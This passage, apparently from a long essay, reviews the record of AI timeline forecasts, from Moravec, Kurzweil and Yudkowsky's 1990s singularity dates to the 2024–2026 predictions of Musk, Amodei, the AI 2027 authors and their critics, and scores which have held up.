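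Hanson also pointed out that progress had tracked computing power in fields such as speech and vision. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason, preferring problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec thought such problems needed both knowledge and computing. He has turned out to be mostly right, because language models acquire their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which takes a huge amount of computing.

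### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had published early dates of his own, argued that comparisons with the brain cannot fix a date. The arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing is available,
- how much people know about building minds,
- how much computing a mind requires, given that knowledge.

A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph, but Yudkowsky thought nobody knew the other two well enough, and not knowing either one makes the predicted date unreliable. His example was a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

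The brain's computing power doesn't determine how much computing human-level AI would need. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another, so a skilled designer might need much less computing than the brain uses, though an unskilled one might need vastly more. Yudkowsky made this argument through an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, and Moravec's defenders complained that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's book.

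The defenders also replied, more substantially, that computing was the best single guide to progress because it had grown by many powers of ten while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. And the method had pointed to roughly the right period. An essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that simple neural networks become intelligent if they are large enough, notes that curves like Moravec's put cheap computing for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s, the decade in which neural networks took off. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also compared computers with the brain and expected superhuman AI within the first third of this century, a forecast that remains open until 2033.

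This supports the method only modestly, because the dates in the table above run from 2014 to 2050, and a range that wide is likely to include the right decade.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version of the method, which offers a better test of it. She made several guesses, most of them based on biology, at how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, then calculated when developers could afford that much. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. In his 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges that her premises held up well but that her date now looks about twenty years too late.

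Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, the forecast had effective computing, which takes better algorithms into account, growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold gap to human-level AI would take about 22 years to close at the forecast rate and about 12 at the actual rate. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

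Yudkowsky was right that ignorance about algorithms could make the predicted date wrong, but the problem was less hopeless than he suggested, because researchers could measure how fast algorithms were improving once they had better data. He also expected shorter timelines partly because someone might discover a completely new approach, but so far the existing one has kept improving without it. The corrected date isn't a success yet, since it uses figures from after 2020 and Alexander likes it mainly because it agrees with current opinion. That opinion has also moved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the central estimates from models based on computing now fall in the 2030s.

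### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil is a successful inventor whose work includes a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people. He believes that better technology speeds up the development of still better technology, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he was confident that by 2029 researchers would have reverse engineered the brain and built an AI that could pass as human. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

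In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity. By then, he expected the machine intelligence created each year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Unlike Good, he has not postponed his dates, and he kept both 2029 and 2045 in a 2024 sequel. He could be right about 2029 for the wrong reason, because he expected AI to come from reverse engineering the brain, and today's systems did not.

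Kurzweil has been less consistent about life expectancy. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted. He based the original forecast on the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually. Dan Luu found that the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

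Luu also objected to how Kurzweil extended the trend in computing. Kurzweil claimed that computing was growing faster than exponentially, but the upward bend in one of his curves depended heavily on a single data point from before silicon chips. Chip engineers at the time widely expected growth to slow.

### 86% or 7%

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record as a reason to trust his dates. By his own count, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu checked the predictions in a Wikipedia list that an article had cited to support this figure, and found 7% correct.

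The two scores may not cover the same predictions, and the number of predictions depends on who counts them. In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marked 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap, since Kurzweil's 86% falls only to 78% without the 12 near misses. The meaning of words such as "common" matters more. In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie examined how Kurzweil defended several predictions for 2009 that a blogger had marked wrong.

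| Prediction for 2009 | Why Kurzweil counted it as correct | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Many chips, perhaps most, already used vertical stacking | They were a niche product. A 2008 survey expected them to make up about 25% of memory chips and 6% of the rest by 2015 |
| Eyeglass displays project images into people's eyes | Some existed, and he hadn't said they would be common | Hardly anyone wore them |
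| People commonly use software to translate phone calls | Smartphone apps appeared at the end of 2009 | Very few people could have been using apps that new |

Sentences that contain more than one prediction are also hard to score. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. In 2009 the first claim was true, but the second was false unless phones are counted. A scorer who treats the claims separately can mark one of the two correct, while a scorer who treats them as a single prediction may give him no credit.

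A prediction can also be correct and still deserve little credit. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to fit in people's clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was wrong. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, IEEE Spectrum points out that they were already doing so when he made the prediction.

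Stuart Armstrong, who led the study of famous AI predictions discussed earlier, tried to get a less partisan score by asking volunteers to judge the predictions in the 1999 book. They judged about half of those for 2009 right and half wrong, but more than half of those for 2019 wrong. These results are more believable than either 86% or 7%, because they don't depend on the judgement of Kurzweil or a single critic. They also suggest that his accuracy falls as he looks further ahead, which is a reason to be cautious about his predictions for 2029 and 2045.

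The stricter readings can make Kurzweil look more wrong than he was. Three-dimensional memory chips and phone translation are common now, so he was right about the technology but predicted it several years too early.

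## Yudkowsky and the futurists of the 1990s

Yudkowsky later criticised Moravec for using the growth of computing to predict when AI would arrive, but he had used much the same method for his own first prediction. Between 1996 and 2001 he named several years for the singularity, ranging from 2005 to 2025. All of those years have passed, and he has since disowned everything he wrote in that period.

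### The Extropians list

Yudkowsky gave many of these dates on the Extropians mailing list, an email group for people who hoped technology would free them from limits such as ageing and death. In November 1996, aged 17, he told the list about a new essay in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay advised readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

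Many members of the list predicted near dates, and many complained about such predictions. When members said that the idea encouraged cultishness and passivity, Yudkowsky (1996) answered in *Re: Singularity-worship* that he might be mistaken, but "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong". In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to organise a more careful debate. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, 13 did, and a two-week discussion on the list followed. Futurists outside the list disagreed about dates too. Smart (2001) reported in *What is the Singularity?* that expert estimates ranged from 20 to 140 years away.

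### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity", begins with the fact that computing speed doubles every two years. In the next steps, quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), he reasoned that because engineers produce the doublings, speed doubles every two years of work. If AI systems do the engineering, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the machines experience them. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the whole series takes four years, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described 14 years later.

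Yudkowsky dated the intelligence explosion by estimating when computers would match the brain's raw processing power, and arrived at 2021. It is unclear whether he expected the explosion to start or finish that year. If it started in 2021, it would finish in 2025, the date he later said he had moved away from.

The argument rests on the assumption that only thinking slows down computer design. Suppose instead that each two-year doubling consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of building factories and making chips, and that only the thinking speeds up. The first doubling still takes two years and the second takes 15 months, but none can take less than six months. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of the usual 20, but the speed never becomes infinite.

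Yudkowsky also assumed that each doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the one before, machines that think twice as fast still need two years to achieve it, and progress doesn't accelerate.

The date also depends on the assumption that machines will be able to do an engineer's job as soon as the hardware is powerful enough. Yudkowsky at one time put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁷ operations a second. By 2021 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, could do about four times that, but no program could replace a team of chip designers.

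### A forecast made from other forecasts

By October 1997 Yudkowsky had a different date for the singularity. After a list member placed him in the "any day now" camp, Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that he meant this more as a possibility than a probability, and that he thought the most probable date was 2008.

He called this his "oddest calculating method yet". He figured that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for every year that passed. The expected wait had therefore fallen from 55 years to 25. If it kept shrinking by two years annually, it would reach zero in 2007 or 2008.

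Finney (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, objected that the singularity always seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away, in which case it would never arrive. He also doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted it for 2035. The older forecasts support him. In 1970 Good expected his machine in about 1994, and in 1976 Moravec thought human equivalence would be within reach in a decade. By 1995 forecasters were giving later dates, the opposite of the trend Yudkowsky extrapolated.

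Another subscriber thought that few people would find 2008 a reasonable date, and doubted that computer performance per dollar would double five times in the next ten years. Performance per dollar did double five times in that period, but the singularity didn't come.

### Targets and forecasts

Some of Yudkowsky's dates were goals. In October 1999 he posted a "hoped-for timeline" in *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). In it, an organisation called the Singularity Institute starts running an AI on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power from around the world. By 9 a.m. the AI is rewriting itself. An hour later it takes over a small laboratory in the Institute's basement, and the singularity occurs at 2 p.m. Because he was describing what he hoped would happen, it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction, but the timetable shows how sudden he thought an intelligence explosion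 could be.

A few months later, he distinguished more carefully between his target date and his forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself. He added that this was "not the most likely date" and forecast AI for 2020 if progress continued at its current rate.

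The target was earlier because Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He expected people to use it for weapons that might kill everyone, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent this. He had given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and by 2000 he thought it had even odds of arriving by 2010. It still hasn't arrived, so although the target was a goal and not a prediction, the forecast behind it failed.

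The project also depended on money. Yudkowsky guessed that it needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He and two colleagues founded the real Singularity Institute in July 2000. In a later version of "Staring into the Singularity", he wrote that he had a "target date", not a projection of when the singularity would occur. He would have liked the date to be 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of managing that if someone gave him $100 million a year. The Institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

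Yudkowsky never received $100 million a year, so the claim about 2005 was never tested. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's fundraiser in the winter of 2005–06 sought $100,000 in donations, which the investor Peter Thiel agreed to match. AI companies have since spent far more than $100 million a year, with much better computers, and have taken much longer than five years to get as far as they have, so Yudkowsky was very probably wrong about what the money could buy.

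Critics have sometimes treated the goal as a forecast. The writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that people tend to predict that the singularity will happen within their own lifetimes, listed Yudkowsky's date simply as 2005.

### From 2025 to 2008

Yudkowsky soon blurred the distinction between his target and his forecast. In January 2001 he told the Extropians list that his date for when the singularity "will occur" had moved from 2025 to 2008. His forecast, which a year earlier had been ten years later than his target, was now two years before it.

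A list member asked him why. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, gave four reasons:

1. He had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, without waiting for the whole human race to pool its computing power.
2. He had cut his estimate of the computing needed for human-level intelligence by three or four powers of ten, because he thought the brain used huge numbers of slow neurons at once to do what a fast chip could do in sequence.
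3. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
4. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to imagine drawing a state pension, and started asking when he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the singularity.

The second reason could explain the whole change. Three or four powers of ten equal 10 to 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that takes 15 to 20 years, which moves the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. The first reason was a claim about his own ability, and the fourth isn't evidence about the date, since a person can plan for an early singularity without thinking it likely.

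He still allowed for dates up to 2020, but said that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected singularity.

Samantha Atkins, another member, asked where the project's plans, funding and staff were. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The Institute was waiting for tax-exempt status and would then need a detailed design, money and "highly intelligent engineers". Atkins also asked for evidence and peer review of his argument about neurons, and he answered that his responsibility was to make his best guess from the best argument he had, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

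Fehlinger (2001), the member who had asked about the date, was also doubtful. In *What's in store for 2008?*, he expected desktop computers in 2008 to have gigabytes of memory and hundreds of gigabytes of storage, and did not see how such machines could produce a singularity without a breakthrough. He was right about the memory, the storage and the singularity, but he also expected processors to run at ten gigahertz, about three times their actual speed.

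Elsewhere in 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that his team's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The singularity didn't arrive even within this wider range, which makes the miss more serious.

Boys Who Cried AI lists 2010 as the predicted year, which leaves out half of the forecast's range. But that range ended at the end of 2020, so the site correctly lists the forecast as wrong.

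| Date given | When he gave it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996 | Forecast from hardware |
| 2008 | 1997 | Most probable date |
| 8 January 2008 | 1999 | Hope |
| 2010, preferably 2005 | 2000 | Target |
| 2020 | 2000 | Forecast at the current rate of progress |
| 2008, or as late as 2020 | January 2001 | Best guess |
| 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Guess for his own team's AI |

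### What he took back

Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. On his website, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". All the dates in the table fall before both cut-offs.

Yudkowsky also gave up the idea that anyone could calculate a date, as his criticism of Moravec shows. He told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He added that someone who doesn't know where that point lies should consider a wide range of dates, rather than be confident that it is far off.

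Yudkowsky kept the intelligence explosion, but his version no longer depends on computer speed doubling every two years. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find another that is k times as large. If k stays above 1, the improvements keep growing and Good's explosion follows. If k is below 1, they shrink and the process fizzles out. With k at ½, for example, all the improvements together add up to only twice the first.

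Yudkowsky thinks k is probably above 1. He points out that chess programs kept improving after they passed the human level, and that human brains are far more capable than chimpanzees' without being vastly larger. These facts suggest that nothing special stops progress at that level. They are weaker evidence about k, because people improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains, whereas k describes a mind improving itself.

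The change of mind Yudkowsky has written about most is over whether superhuman minds would be ethical. In 1996 he assumed they would be. By December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he was calling his belief in their "inevitable benevolence" a mistake. The Institute, which he had helped found to build a self-improving AI, eventually turned to research on making such machines safe.

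### How much the retraction is worth

Critics argue that Yudkowsky retracted the wrong thing. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, notes that when Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he mainly regrets underestimating how hard it would be to make AI safe. Garfinkel had found no place where Yudkowsky publicly took his forecasting errors into account. *Boys Who Cried AI* states that Yudkowsky did publicly call this class of prediction an error, but it cites Garfinkel's post, which argues nearly the opposite.

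Garfinkel sees a similar pattern in Yudkowsky's earlier and later predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first, much as he now expects AI to. By 2008, seven years after announcing that he could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, he had dropped the date but kept one of the main assumptions behind it. In a debate with Hanson that year, he still imagined a small team having a few deep insights and building a self-improving AI in a basement, with little computing power. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and to how much a system knows, and AI has developed more as Hanson expected.

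Garfinkel admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the earliest of them. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either left out or more explicitly defended his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's defenders think such lists punish people for having ideas. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Garfinkel that most people without a mixed record have never made big claims, and that some misses are "the price of entry" for original work. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He suggested correcting for this, for example by assuming Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, while still taking his worldview seriously. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without giving unusually accurate probabilities.

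The critics have the stronger case about Yudkowsky's confidence, since a retraction that doesn't examine why the dates were wrong gives little reason to expect better judgement next time. But his claim has changed, because he no longer derives a date from a calculation. He told Horgan that trying to forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people" never works. That goes too far, because a forecaster's record is useful when the forecast is mostly a hunch, as the 2008 date was. It is much less useful for judging whether k is above 1, which Yudkowsky supports with evidence others can check.

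## Forecasts by AI companies, researchers and sceptics, 2024 to 2026

Yudkowsky has stopped calculating dates, but several heads of AI companies now give them in public. Most of their deadlines were six months to five years away, so some have already passed. Other forecasters in the same period made the opposite mistake by expecting AI to improve far more slowly than it did.

### Musk's deadlines

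In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He also thought that AI's total computing would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the whole statement in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

Musk reasoned that the amount of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, alongside many software breakthroughs. He extrapolated hardware growth as Moravec did, but at a faster rate and without an estimate of the brain's computing power, so his argument doesn't support 2025 any more than 2027.

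Musk's first forecast was wrong, as its deadline passed at the end of 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, but several teenagers scored higher, even though mathematics was one of AI's best subjects. His forecast about all humans combined runs until April 2029, but it will be hard to judge because it refers to "sort of sentient compute".

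On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus thinks this is the old prediction with a new date, although the new one leaves out physical work and requires superhuman performance at every digital task. If we treat the two as one forecast, the deadline moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 over 28 months, so the wait shrank only from 20 months to 16.

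Musk gave other dates at around the same time, which improved his chances of later being able to point to a correct one. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported his forecast that this would happen by 2031. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that in September he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

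### Amodei on code and powerful AI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the claim quietly narrowed to code "at Anthropic" after the deadline passed. A contributor to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei was probably wrong but that the true figure might be pretty high.

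Most people would take "the code" to mean code in general, and in that sense the forecast failed in September 2025. It missed by much less than Musk's did, because the share of code that AI wrote was rising fast and was already high at some companies.

Amodei was more careful about powerful AI, by which he meant roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work on its own for days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He gave no latest date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, telling the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

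| Forecaster | When made | Claim | Last date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Closed, wrong |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI computing exceeds all humans | April 2029 | Open |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | None | Can't be scored |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Closed, wrong for code in general |
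| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Musk's 2025 forecast and Amodei's 90% forecast as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as a hit. But the site chooses the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong, and some of its verdicts are debatable. In 2016, for example, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The site marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but employment figures don't show whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do.

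Counting Yudkowsky's forecast as the one hit is also generous. He said the chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was at least 16%, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but neither of them expected it to happen.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers so that readers can check whether progress matches the forecast.

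The year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely, not the date by which they thought the event would probably happen. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 25% and 2028 15%, and spreads the remaining half thinly over later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2027 is only 35%.

When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median to 2028. Other members of the team had medians up to the early 2030s. The post suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the absence of superintelligence in 2027 would not count much against the team's forecasts.

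In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions with the actual result. They found that progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, AI 2027 predicted that scores on a test of fixing real software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

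Critics thought the average hid the most important measure, "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo put this down mainly to having overestimated uplift at the start of the story. That explains the low figure, but the overestimate was still a mistake in the forecast.

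By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the new figure isn't strictly comparable with the 65%. The story also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened. The biggest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the forecasters had chosen.

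The same update explains how the authors now estimate when AI companies will have an automated coder, a system so useful that a company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes that AI already makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the automated coder corresponds to 20 times, and that the amount by which this multiple exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

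The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed present speed-up. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for this is 1.04 times. If that were right, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030. The figure he uses, 2 times, is a judgement based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much faster AI made them.

These dates have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that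 AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

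So within three months, their model had badly underestimated the speed of progress. Several simpler extrapolations agree with the new date, mostly falling between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of them also use Anthropic's own figures, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's report. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

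The November forecasts run until the end of 2027. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a miss won't count against them if governments or companies hold back AI development.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months, including his own. Todd is not neutral, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he published his wrong forecasts with their figures, and most of them underestimated progress, which sceptics wouldn't expect.

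His clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
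| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

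*Task length is the time the task takes a person. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events.*

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who expects 6% next will soon be making forecasts that are far too low.

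The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is better supported for 2026 than for 2025, when some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025; the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill and, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, 7 points too high on the bug-fixing test.

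AI researchers made the least accurate forecast. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

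Later forecasts were better but still much too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study that collects regular forecasts from specialists, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

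These failed forecasts were about AI's abilities, particularly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Forecasts about AI's wider effects held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A singularity would require these abilities to transform the world quickly, so a machine that proves theorems decades earlier than forecast supports only part of the claim that one is imminent.

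### "Six months" means six to 18

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. When they say something will happen in six months, he suggests assuming it will take six to 18 months.

This can be applied to longer forecasts in two ways. If the delay is never more than a year, Musk's date of the end of 2025 becomes the end of 2026 at the latest, which is only a few weeks away, and he will almost certainly miss that date too. If the wait is multiplied by up to three, his 20 months become as many as 60, which moves the deadline to April 2029. For the forecast he made in August 2026, the deadline would be the end of 2028 by the first method and August 2030 by the second.

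Todd's words fit either reading, but neither helps much with Musk's forecasts. The first already looks too generous to him, and the second allows so much time that it is hard to test. The rule also came after the events it describes. Older forecasters would have broken even the generous version. Simon predicted success at chess within ten years, and it took forty.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's 2025 essay, objected to giving company leaders' dates any weight. The commenter argued that leaders need investors and short timelines attract money, so "It's their job to overhype." That is a good reason to discount their forecasts, but we can't tell from it by how much. Over these 18 months, adding a year to the leaders' dates would have produced more accurate forecasts than those of the researchers in the 2024 survey, who had much less to gain from hype.

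### Marcus's case, and the sceptics' own record

Marcus's main complaint is not the wrong dates themselves. He argues that Musk moves a failed date back without mentioning the old one, as he did for a decade with driverless cars, and that journalists report the new date without checking. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 and the 2026 forecasts, and says he got no reply. Musk may have had reasons to ignore the offer other than doubt about his forecasts.

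He joked on 2 September 2026 that readers could come back in two years, or two weeks, and find that Musk's dates had shifted again. Musk gave the date as "2027 or 2028" about three weeks later.

Changing a predicted date is reasonable when there is new evidence. *AI 2027* has changed its dates several times, but it publishes the old figure next to the new one and explains the difference, so anyone can see how wrong the old one was. Marcus's complaint about Musk is fair because Musk does neither. Marcus's example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is weaker. Altman said in 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could, and in September 2026 that a year earlier he hadn't expected to be on a short path to superintelligence. The first claim was exaggerated, but the two don't contradict each other, and in the second Altman admits he changed his mind.

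Marcus was right about 2025, but his other main test is still open. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. They range from tasks ordinary people can do to tasks very few can, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. In September 2026, Marcus estimated that approximately zero had been solved. That looks too low, since one challenge was to convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose into a form a computer can check, and AI systems can now do a lot of this.

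Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By the standard he applies to Musk, that dismissal counts as a failed prediction. Marcus also made it without qualification, whereas Musk attached a "probably" to his date for 2025.

Many sceptical claims can't be scored because they have no date. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that worries about AI might be a serious wrong turn for effective altruism, a charitable movement. His claim had no deadline, but in *The AI people have been right a lot* he now says he was extremely obviously wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the more startling forecasts of 2024, that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews notes that this was too low and that the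 total is heading for $650–700 billion.

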